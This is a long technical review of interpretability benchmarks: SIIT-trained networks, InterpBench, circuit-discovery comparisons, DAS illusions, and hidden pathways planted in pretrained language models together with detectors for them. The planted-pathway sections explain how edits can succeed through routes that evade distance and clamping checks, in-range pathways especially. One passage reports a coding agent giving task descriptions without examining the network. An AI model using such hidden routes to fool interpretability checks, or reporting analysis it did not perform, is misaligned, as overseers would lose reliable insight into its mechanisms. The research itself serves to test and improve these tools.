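IIT never patches components that are not paired with a variable, so they can influence the output in ways that the program does not describe. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the program 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. One network that would fit their description adds up

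A = 3x, B = 1 + x, C = 1 − x,

where A is the node in the circuit. The terms in x from B and C cancel, so the output is always 3x + 2. The network also passes every IIT test. For x = 1, the nodes are 3, 2 and 0, and the output is 5. Patching in A from a run with x = 4 changes the output to 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which is exactly what the program gives for 4.

Yet B and C clearly matter. Patching in B from the run with x = 4 gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, although a node outside the circuit should leave the output at 5. Strict IIT (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues introduced, adds a loss for such cases:

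loss[ y_b, N(b; U ← s) ],

where y_b is the correct output for b and U is a component that is not paired with any variable. In the example, the patch to B would now produce an error of 3, and training would push B and C towards constants.

The strict loss does not require those constants to be zero. A network with A = 3x, B = 1 and C = 1 passes every test, but setting B to zero lowers the output to 3x + 1, so part of the calculation still lies outside the intended circuit.

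### InterpBench and its checks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. They count 85 models based on Tracr programs and one that fills in a name in a sentence, while two later papers report 84 of the first kind and two of the second. They generated 26 of the programs with GPT-4 and took 59 from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs and compiled models by Thurnherr and Scheurer. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so some heads lie outside the circuit.

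The name task shows why such a collection is useful. Researchers had often tested circuit-finding methods against a hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Gupta and colleagues patched GPT-2's components one at a time, some outside this circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A method whose result differed from the hand-found circuit might therefore have been right.

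They published detailed checks for the name model and the first 16 program-based models they trained. For each attention head and feedforward block, they measured how often patching it from another input changed the output. Patching a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and for nearly all of these components it changed none. In models trained with ordinary IIT, several components outside the circuit had large effects. Patching most components inside the circuits changed the output often, but one component in a network that copies its input had no measurable effect. A method that left this component out would score lower even though the component does not seem to matter.

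Replacing single components with their average activations gave similar results, but setting them to zero did not. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit changed at least 75% of outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers already consider zeroing unreliable. Constant contributions like B = 1 may also explain part of the result.

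A harder test replaces all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The network that computes the running fraction of x's, the same task as in the Tracr example, made large errors for a value between 0 and 1. None of its answers were within 0.05 of the correct value, and only 29% were within 0.1. Changing so many components at once may push the activations far from any that occurred in training, but the components may also compensate for each other, which the original strict loss cannot detect because it patches only one at a time. When Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, they patched a random half of these components together.

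### How realistic the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues also compared their networks with ordinary transformers, trained only to give correct answers. For the fraction task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions in one layer was 6.87 for the compiled and ordinary networks, but only 0.16 for the SIIT and ordinary networks.

They then removed the parts that ACDC, a circuit-finding method, had rejected and measured how accuracy fell as they made the method stricter. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for SIIT networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. ACDC also usually found the circuit more easily in the compiled networks, which supports the objection that they are an easy test.

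This is good evidence that SIIT networks resemble ordinary networks of the same size on the same task. But each of these networks performs only one task, whereas a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same weights.

### Ranking methods that search for circuits

Circuit-discovery methods treat a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Gupta and colleagues tested these:

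- ACDC works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the effect is below a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps the output accurate while removing as much as possible. The mask can apply to nodes or to edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once by multiplying the change a patch would make by the gradient of the output error.
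- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients at several points between the two inputs instead of using a single one.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison uses only the first 16 program-based models. The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's score on a random model exceeds the other method's score on a random model, counting ties as half.

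| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than EAP and node-based probing, but not significantly different from EAP-IG or edge-based probing. An earlier evaluation on a few tasks had found little difference between ACDC and probing, so the larger collection helped show ACDC's advantage over node-based probing.

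The evidence for a difference between ACDC and edge-based probing is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.028 implies. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but with 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541. The reported values probably come from a test that compares the two methods on each model. ACDC may therefore have a small but consistent advantage, though the evidence even for that is weak because the p-value comes from one of ten comparisons between methods.

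EAP may also have scored low for a reason specific to these networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks made no errors on the validation data. A method that relies on gradients could therefore fail on these networks and still work on a language model.

### Later tests of the benchmark

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to train a graph neural network to find circuits. They trained it on the activations, gradients and correct circuits of some models, then tested it on others. To keep the training and test models separate, they first had to check which models were really different.

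Of the 84 program-based models, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and the published version of one more model was defective. A test on all 84 would therefore include far fewer independent examples. Tan and colleagues also tried to add 30 TracrBench programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. SIIT evidently does not work for every program, at least with their settings.

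They tested the methods on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one of their own. The ranking depended on how they calculated the AUROC. When they used circuits of ten fixed sizes, as another benchmark does, EAP-IG had the highest median. When they used every possible threshold, ACDC came first with 0.979, followed by EAP-IG with 0.975 and plain EAP with 0.960. EAP had done much worse in the original comparison. The graph network scored about 0.95 either way.

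A method can achieve these high scores without finding most of the circuit. A typical true circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges, so even if a method ranks most irrelevant edges low, many can remain near the top. Tan and colleagues therefore limited each method to as many edges as the true circuit has. ACDC then found a median of 56% of the true edges, and 71% of the edges it selected were correct. For EAP-IG, both figures were 58%.

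They also measured how well the selected edges preserve the model's behaviour, a score that researchers can use on any model. Node-based probing did better than the graph network on this score (0.861 against 0.820) but worse at identifying the true edges (average precision of 0.352 against 0.489). Without a known circuit, researchers would have seen only the first result and might have preferred the less accurate method.

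Part of the difficulty is that these methods give each edge a separate score. If two edges carry the same signal, patching either one may change nothing while patching both changes the answer. Tan and colleagues measure this as

δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of patching each edge alone and δ₁₂ is the effect of patching both. When two edges enter the same component and the changes are small, this difference depends on second derivatives of the output error. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it ignores the interaction. Their graph network can take connected edges into account, and its median score fell from 0.946 to 0.926 when they removed the links that allow this.

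Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wanted to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and used SIIT-style training to produce 100 networks for each. They then measured whether activations are more alike between networks with the same program than between networks with different programs. The score is near 1 when two groups of networks cannot be told apart by their activations and near 0 when they can.

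The similarity measure was high for networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks solved the task at least 96% of the time, so accuracy could not have revealed these differences. However, the training matched each group to one compiled circuit, so networks that learned the same algorithm independently might be less alike.

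In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the correct circuits and asked them to explain each component. They labelled each of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles, such as combining two values or moving information between positions. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role.

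Agents could also give correct answers without intervening on the network. On 31 circuits, Khan and colleagues compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same model without their fixed procedure. The two agents were equally likely to describe the overall task correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it never loaded the network and guessed the task from example inputs and outputs. A correct description of these simple programs is therefore weak evidence that an agent has examined the circuit.

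### Small circuits and larger models

The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark average about two components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *MIB* includes ordinary language models, call the InterpBench tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions a wider concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. For example, Khan and colleagues found that the agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which narrowly gave the best explanations on their benchmark, correctly explained only one of ten components in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B.

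Researchers also cannot use networks trained with SIIT to check whether methods such as DAS find the right subspace for a variable. SIIT assigns each program variable to whole attention heads or feedforward blocks, so the directions within them that store it are unknown. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces during training, which would make this check possible.

They also argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in these small networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That is reasonable if the method fails because the circuit is too complicated for it, but EAP may have failed because the gradients were unusually small. To tell these cases apart, researchers could train networks to implement the same program at different levels of accuracy and test whether EAP improves as the gradients grow.

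## Hidden pathways planted in pretrained models

An edit that produces the expected answer can mislead researchers more than one that fails, because the model may have reached the answer by a route it never uses on ordinary inputs. Researchers cannot tell from compiled and trained circuits how serious this problem is in a language model, since each circuit performs only one small task. They have therefore started to plant hidden routes in pretrained language models. They can then switch a route off to check which edits depended on it.

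### A working direction made of two useless ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three internal numbers to show how a patch can create a new route. For an input x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃,

so the output always equals x. The third number carries the input to the output. The first also equals the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0.

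Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is correct if h₃ stores the input. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along v is 4/√2. Patching along v therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

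The direction v differs between the two runs only because of h₁, which has no effect on the output, and v affects the output only through h₂, which never varies on real inputs. Yet judged by the output alone, v appears to store the input as well as h₃ does. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, h₂ dormant, and the apparent success an "interpretability illusion".

DAS can find such directions because it looks for any subspace in which patching gives the desired output. Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with the John-and-Mary task, in which the model has to fill in the right name. They searched for a direction that records which name came first, both in the feedforward block of layer 8 (counting from 0), which earlier research had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream just after it. A matrix maps the block's 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs,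 so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block cannot affect anything later.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

| What they patched | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
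| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the second row counts only what the three most important later attention heads read.)

In the feedforward block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so an effective direction is poor evidence that the block learned to represent the order of the names. They expect such directions in most feedforward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream itself, because everything the earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

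### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and checks whether the patch still works. In the three-number network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and the output depends on the activations only along (0, 2, 1). Removing the part with no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only a fifth of the change the full direction produces.

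This result depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means using a vector of length 1, and the output is then 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because its remaining part also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction does even better than the genuine one, with an output of 2.6. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the genuine direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the remaining part can point in many different directions.

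Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The patch in the feedforward block reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, whereas their own search in the residual stream reached 70%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that moves the preference almost halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, but even a high score would not have shown that the model normally uses the direction.

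The remaining dispute is over what counts as a mechanism. One can describe the small network as copying its input in two ways that partly cancel, as in x − x + x, and in that description v belongs to one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many blocks in a language model contain variables that cancel exactly, but they concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. Nobody knew GPT-2's actual mechanism, so neither side could check its view against it.

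### Activations that no input produces

Other kinds of edit can cause similar problems. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. For example, suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found such shifts in real networks when they steered with the average difference between two classes, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, or patched with a variant of DAS.

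Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing that follows. A shift can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a number and the shift doesn't change that sign.

For a misleading case, Grant and colleagues built a small network with the score

s = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

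where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The network answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. Inputs from class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs from class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third term is 0 for all four.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two terms are then 0 and the third is 0.5, so the answer changes to "A", but only because of a unit that no real input activates. The second class-B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Its answer also changes to "A", but its score of 0.25 comes from the first term, which some class-A inputs also use.

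Grant and colleagues point out that moving the edited activations to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations removes the first success. But in both cases that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where s = 0, so the correction also removes the second success, which used an ordinary unit.

An unusual activation can do harm when the aim is to explain the network's normal behaviour, because the explanation depends on which unit responds. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to make the network answer "A". Some changes may also go unnoticed because they affect the output only in untested contexts.

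As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps edited activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. But the penalty applies to both harmless and misleading shifts, and Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell them apart.

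### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Keeping activations realistic would not solve every problem, because the method that translates between a network and an algorithm can itself compute too much of the algorithm. DAS rotates the activations before patching them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with any invertible function φ, called an alignment map. To edit an activation h, one computes φ(h), replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, and applies the inverse of φ.

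They prove that some φ gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
3. At every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
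5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why this is possible. The map can in principle identify the inputs from the activations, and it can choose activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. It could then carry out the algorithm's steps even if the network contains nothing like them.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. With a flexible map, the patched outputs matched the algorithm in 100% of cases, even when the model's weights were random. When they used a linear map on the largest model, the match rate rose only as the model learned the task.

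Such a map is easier to detect than the theorem might suggest. Its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. In the equality task from Geiger and colleagues' work, even the flexible map scored only about 50% for the program that stores the first object, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. Researchers should therefore test an alignment on names or objects it was not trained on, not only on new sentences.

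Restricting the search to linear maps is another safeguard against false matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction seemed unlikely to exclude real variables at the time. But *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, a subject's gender appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

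### How to plant a pathway

In September 2026, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, turned the question into one with a known answer. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks in which a single word determines the answer:

- In subject–verb agreement, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are".
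- In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

An edit changes the residual stream at one layer, and the planted units lie in the feedforward block two or four layers later. Let z(x) be the input to that block at the last token of prompt x, and u a direction of length 1. A planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·z(x) − b), with b = M + ηs.

M is the largest value of u·z across the benchmark prompts, s is the standard deviation of those values, and η is a random number between 0.05 and 0.8. The threshold b is always above M, so the unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt.

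Suppose M = 3, s = 1 and η = 0.5, so b = 3.5. An ordinary prompt with u·z = 2.8 leaves the unit at 0. An edit that raises u·z to 4.5, one standard deviation past the threshold, gives a = 1 and typically shifts the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

Each modified model contains 24 such units. Half respond to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, so an exaggerated version of a normal change can activate them. The other half respond to directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary. Liu and Chen tested four families of pathway:

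- **Silent** pathways consist of new units that change the output scores directly.
- **Hijack** pathways add extra activity to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the extra activity over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each neuron within its normal range. The signal is ten times stronger to make up for this limit.

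### Labelling a success

For every edit, Liu and Chen run the model twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. The margin is the score of the answer the edit should produce minus the score of the other answer. The edit succeeds if the margin is positive.

Suppose the margin is 4 with the pathways on and −1 with them off. The edited model gives the expected answer only because of the pathways, which contribute 5 points, so this is a wrong-mechanism success. If the margin with the pathways off is instead 1, the model gives the expected answer even without them, so the edit is not a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen still call it pathway-dominated because the pathways contribute 3 of the 4 points.

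They labelled more than 900,000 edits in this way, including full patches, steering with average differences, and several versions of DAS. The labels do not depend on anyone's judgement of how the model works, whereas Makelov and Wu had to rely on such judgements in their dispute over GPT-2.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen tested whether measures of how unusual the edited activations are can pick out wrong-mechanism successes from all successful edits. The score is again the AUROC, this time for ranking wrong-mechanism successes above other successes, so guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

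| Method | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activations (two versions) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each direction normally varies | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| A procedure from Grant and colleagues that tests the unusual part of an edit on other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
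| Moving later activations close to natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The most surprising result is in the first row. On the gender task, both versions scored below 0.5 for every model and family, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a pathway that favours the expected answer, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. Treating small distances as suspicious would not solve the problem, because the scores for subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models are close to chance.

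The results also raise doubts about tools that use distance as a warning. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags a patch when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise. This rule labels any large effect from unusual activations pernicious, whichever route produced it. It would also fail to flag a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism if its distance is small.

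### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the edit. They first record each neuron's normal range on prompts that naturally lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then run the edited model again, force every later neuron to stay within its range, and compute

HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin,

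or 0 if this is negative. If clamping reduces the margin from 4 to −1 and a typical margin is 2.5, HPC is 5/2.5 = 2. The calculation needs no labels, so researchers can also use it on models without planted pathways.

Clamping scored at least 0.82 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. These scores are high partly because of how the pathways work. A silent unit's normal range contains only 0, so clamping it has almost the same effect as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen obtain the label. For this reason, they describe these three families as a sanity check.

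The in-range family is harder. For example, two neurons might each vary between 0 and 1 but never both be high on a real prompt. If an edit sets both to 0.9, each value is normal and only the combination is new, so clamping changes neither. In-range pathways do this with 128 neurons at once. Clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on this family, except for a score of 0.94 for agreement in GPT-2.

Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models. At each later layer, Liu and Chen found the 30 natural activations most similar to the edited one, moved the edited one towards the directions in which those 30 vary, and then clamped it. On in-range pathways, this scored 0.83 to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.73 to 0.75 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.85 on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen gender score comes from 6 of 24 configurations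 because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes. None of the methods they tested worked reliably when every neuron stayed within its normal range.

### DAS finds the planted routes

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the modified models, without giving it any information about the planted pathways. In a second version, they excluded from its search the 32 directions in which activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This version should rarely succeed if the excluded directions contain most of the relevant information. The table covers silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

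| Model | Gender: DAS successes that are pathway-dominated | Agreement: DAS successes that are pathway-dominated | Gender: success rate of restricted DAS | Gender: restricted successes that are pathway-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

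On the gender task, DAS nearly always relied on the planted route when one was available. It relied on the planted route much less for agreement, especially in GPT-2, where the model's own signal for number is strong. These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning that a search for an effective direction can find a route the model does not normally use, but they do not show that such routes are common, because Liu and Chen planted these routes and chose their strength.

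DAS directions learned on the unmodified model, though genuine, could also activate the pathways when applied too strongly. In the Pythia models, between 39% and 63% of these directions' successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated.

For GPT-2, Liu and Chen also trained DAS with a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less with restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still had 92–100% of its successes dominated by the pathway. The penalty seems to work when DAS has a real alternative to the pathway.

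### Looking for hidden routes in unmodified models

Without a planted pathway, Liu and Chen can't label a successful edit as right or wrong, but they can still compute its HPC. They counted the successful edits with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removes more than a typical margin. They also included the name task here.

For full patches, steering and ordinary DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. When restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B was barred from only the most variable direction and the one DAS had already found, it succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. These results fit Wu and colleagues' view that an intervention can succeed in an unexpected direction without using a hidden route, because the genuine information may be spread over many directions.

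In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1 under the same restriction. All of them came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons that the edit had pushed outside their usual range. These are the best candidates so far for naturally occurring wrong-mechanism successes, but they are unconfirmed because later layers may respond to the clamping itself, which could make the drop in the margin too large.

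Liu and Chen tested how informative the low counts were by applying the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. Ordinary edits on these tasks therefore seldom depend on neurons outside their normal range. They could still depend on unusual combinations of normal values, which this check would almost never detect.

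### What remains artificial

A modified language model is a more realistic test than a small network built for the purpose. Its own mechanism for choosing "is" or "are" comes from training on ordinary text, and a detector has to separate the planted route from everything else the model computes. Liu and Chen could also compare four models of very different sizes, which revealed some large differences that a single toy network would not have shown, such as in the share of DAS successes on agreement that relied on planted pathways.

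The labels cover only the planted pathways. Liu and Chen do not count an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it still works with those pathways off, but it may have used another hidden route already in the model. A detector that correctly flagged an edit for using such a route would lose points. The clean results for ordinary edits in unmodified models make this less of a worry, except for combinations of in-range values, which the detectors also handle worst.

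The planted units are also "silent" only in a narrow sense, because Liu and Chen set each threshold using templates built from 47 pairs of nouns for agreement and 20 pairs for gender. A planted unit might well activate on other text, and a neuron's normal range might be wider if measured on a broader sample. The planted units act only in one feedforward block, at the last token, so the benchmark contains no hidden routes through attention heads or earlier positions.

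Individual results can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, with the same code and settings, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successful edits to 66 of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations. A small improvement from a new detector would mean little without a similarly broad test.

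## Known features and known rules as tests of interpretability tools

Before researchers can edit a variable, they have to decide which direction in the activations represents it, and they can choose wrongly even if the rest of the experiment is sound. For example, the directions from Emneby and colleagues' most accurate probe hardly worked for editing, and DAS often relied on Liu and Chen's planted routes. Probes and DAS also require researchers to name the variable in advance, so they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

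Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this last problem because they learn a list of candidate directions without labels. For an activation x, a standard SAE computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and fᵢ is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training adjusts all the other numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature, name it, and edit the model by adding or subtracting dᵢ.

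Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in an SAE's loss guarantees that a feature's name will be right. Suppose a model uses a "dog" direction for every dog and adds a "retriever" direction for retrievers. An SAE could learn these two directions. It could also learn one feature for retrievers, which is the sum of both directions, and a "dog" feature for all other dogs. The second solution reconstructs the activations equally well, with one active feature for each retriever instead of two. But the feature that a researcher would call "dog" is then inactive for retrievers, so switching it off doesn't change how the model represents them. To find out how often SAEs make such errors, researchers need cases where they already know the features.

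### Board positions as known features

In an early test on Othello-GPT in 2024, Robert Huben found that an SAE had accurate features for only 9 of the 180 board features that supervised probes could find.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of test into two scores. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same size, using activations from after the sixth layer. Their list of known features has one entry for each kind of piece on each square, 128 for Othello and 768 for chess. They used only positions in which White moves next, so "mine" always means white.

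Both scores use F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the fraction of a feature's activations that occur on true cases, and recall is the fraction of true cases on which the feature is active.

- Coverage takes the single SAE feature that best detects each board feature and averages the F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction first finds, on 1,000 games, every SAE feature that is right about some board feature at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, it predicts a piece whenever any of the matching SAE features is active, and calculates F1 for the whole board.

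| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage may be much lower than reconstruction because several SAE features can each detect part of the same board property. Suppose three features detect a white knight on f3, each in a different third of the positions where one stands there, and none gives a false positive. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect while coverage is 0.5.

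For editing, low coverage matters more. Someone who switched off one of these three features would miss the knight in two-thirds of positions. This may partly explain why edits built from SAE features barely worked in Davis and colleagues' chess model, but Karvonen and colleagues made no edits that could test that explanation.

The linear probes are trained with labels for every board feature, so they show what can be read from the activations rather than what a method without labels should achieve. The test also covers only a chosen list of board features. In chess, the researchers added strategic features, such as whether a piece is pinned, but an SAE's score still doesn't count any feature they left out.

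Even so, tests using the known features showed differences between SAEs that the usual measures did not show. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 features did better than SAEs with 4,096 on coverage and board reconstruction, though they looked no better when compared on the number of active features and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations.

### Activations made from a known list

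To know the directions as well as the features, researchers can generate artificial activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They then made each activation by adding up about 20 of these directions with random positive strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on the results and gave each one the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. A true direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE direction was above 0.8. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

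1 − (mean squared error of x̂) / (variance of x).

When all features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3. The fourth SAE, TopK, found 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

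They then made some features much more common than others, as some seem to be in real models. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them for the most common features.

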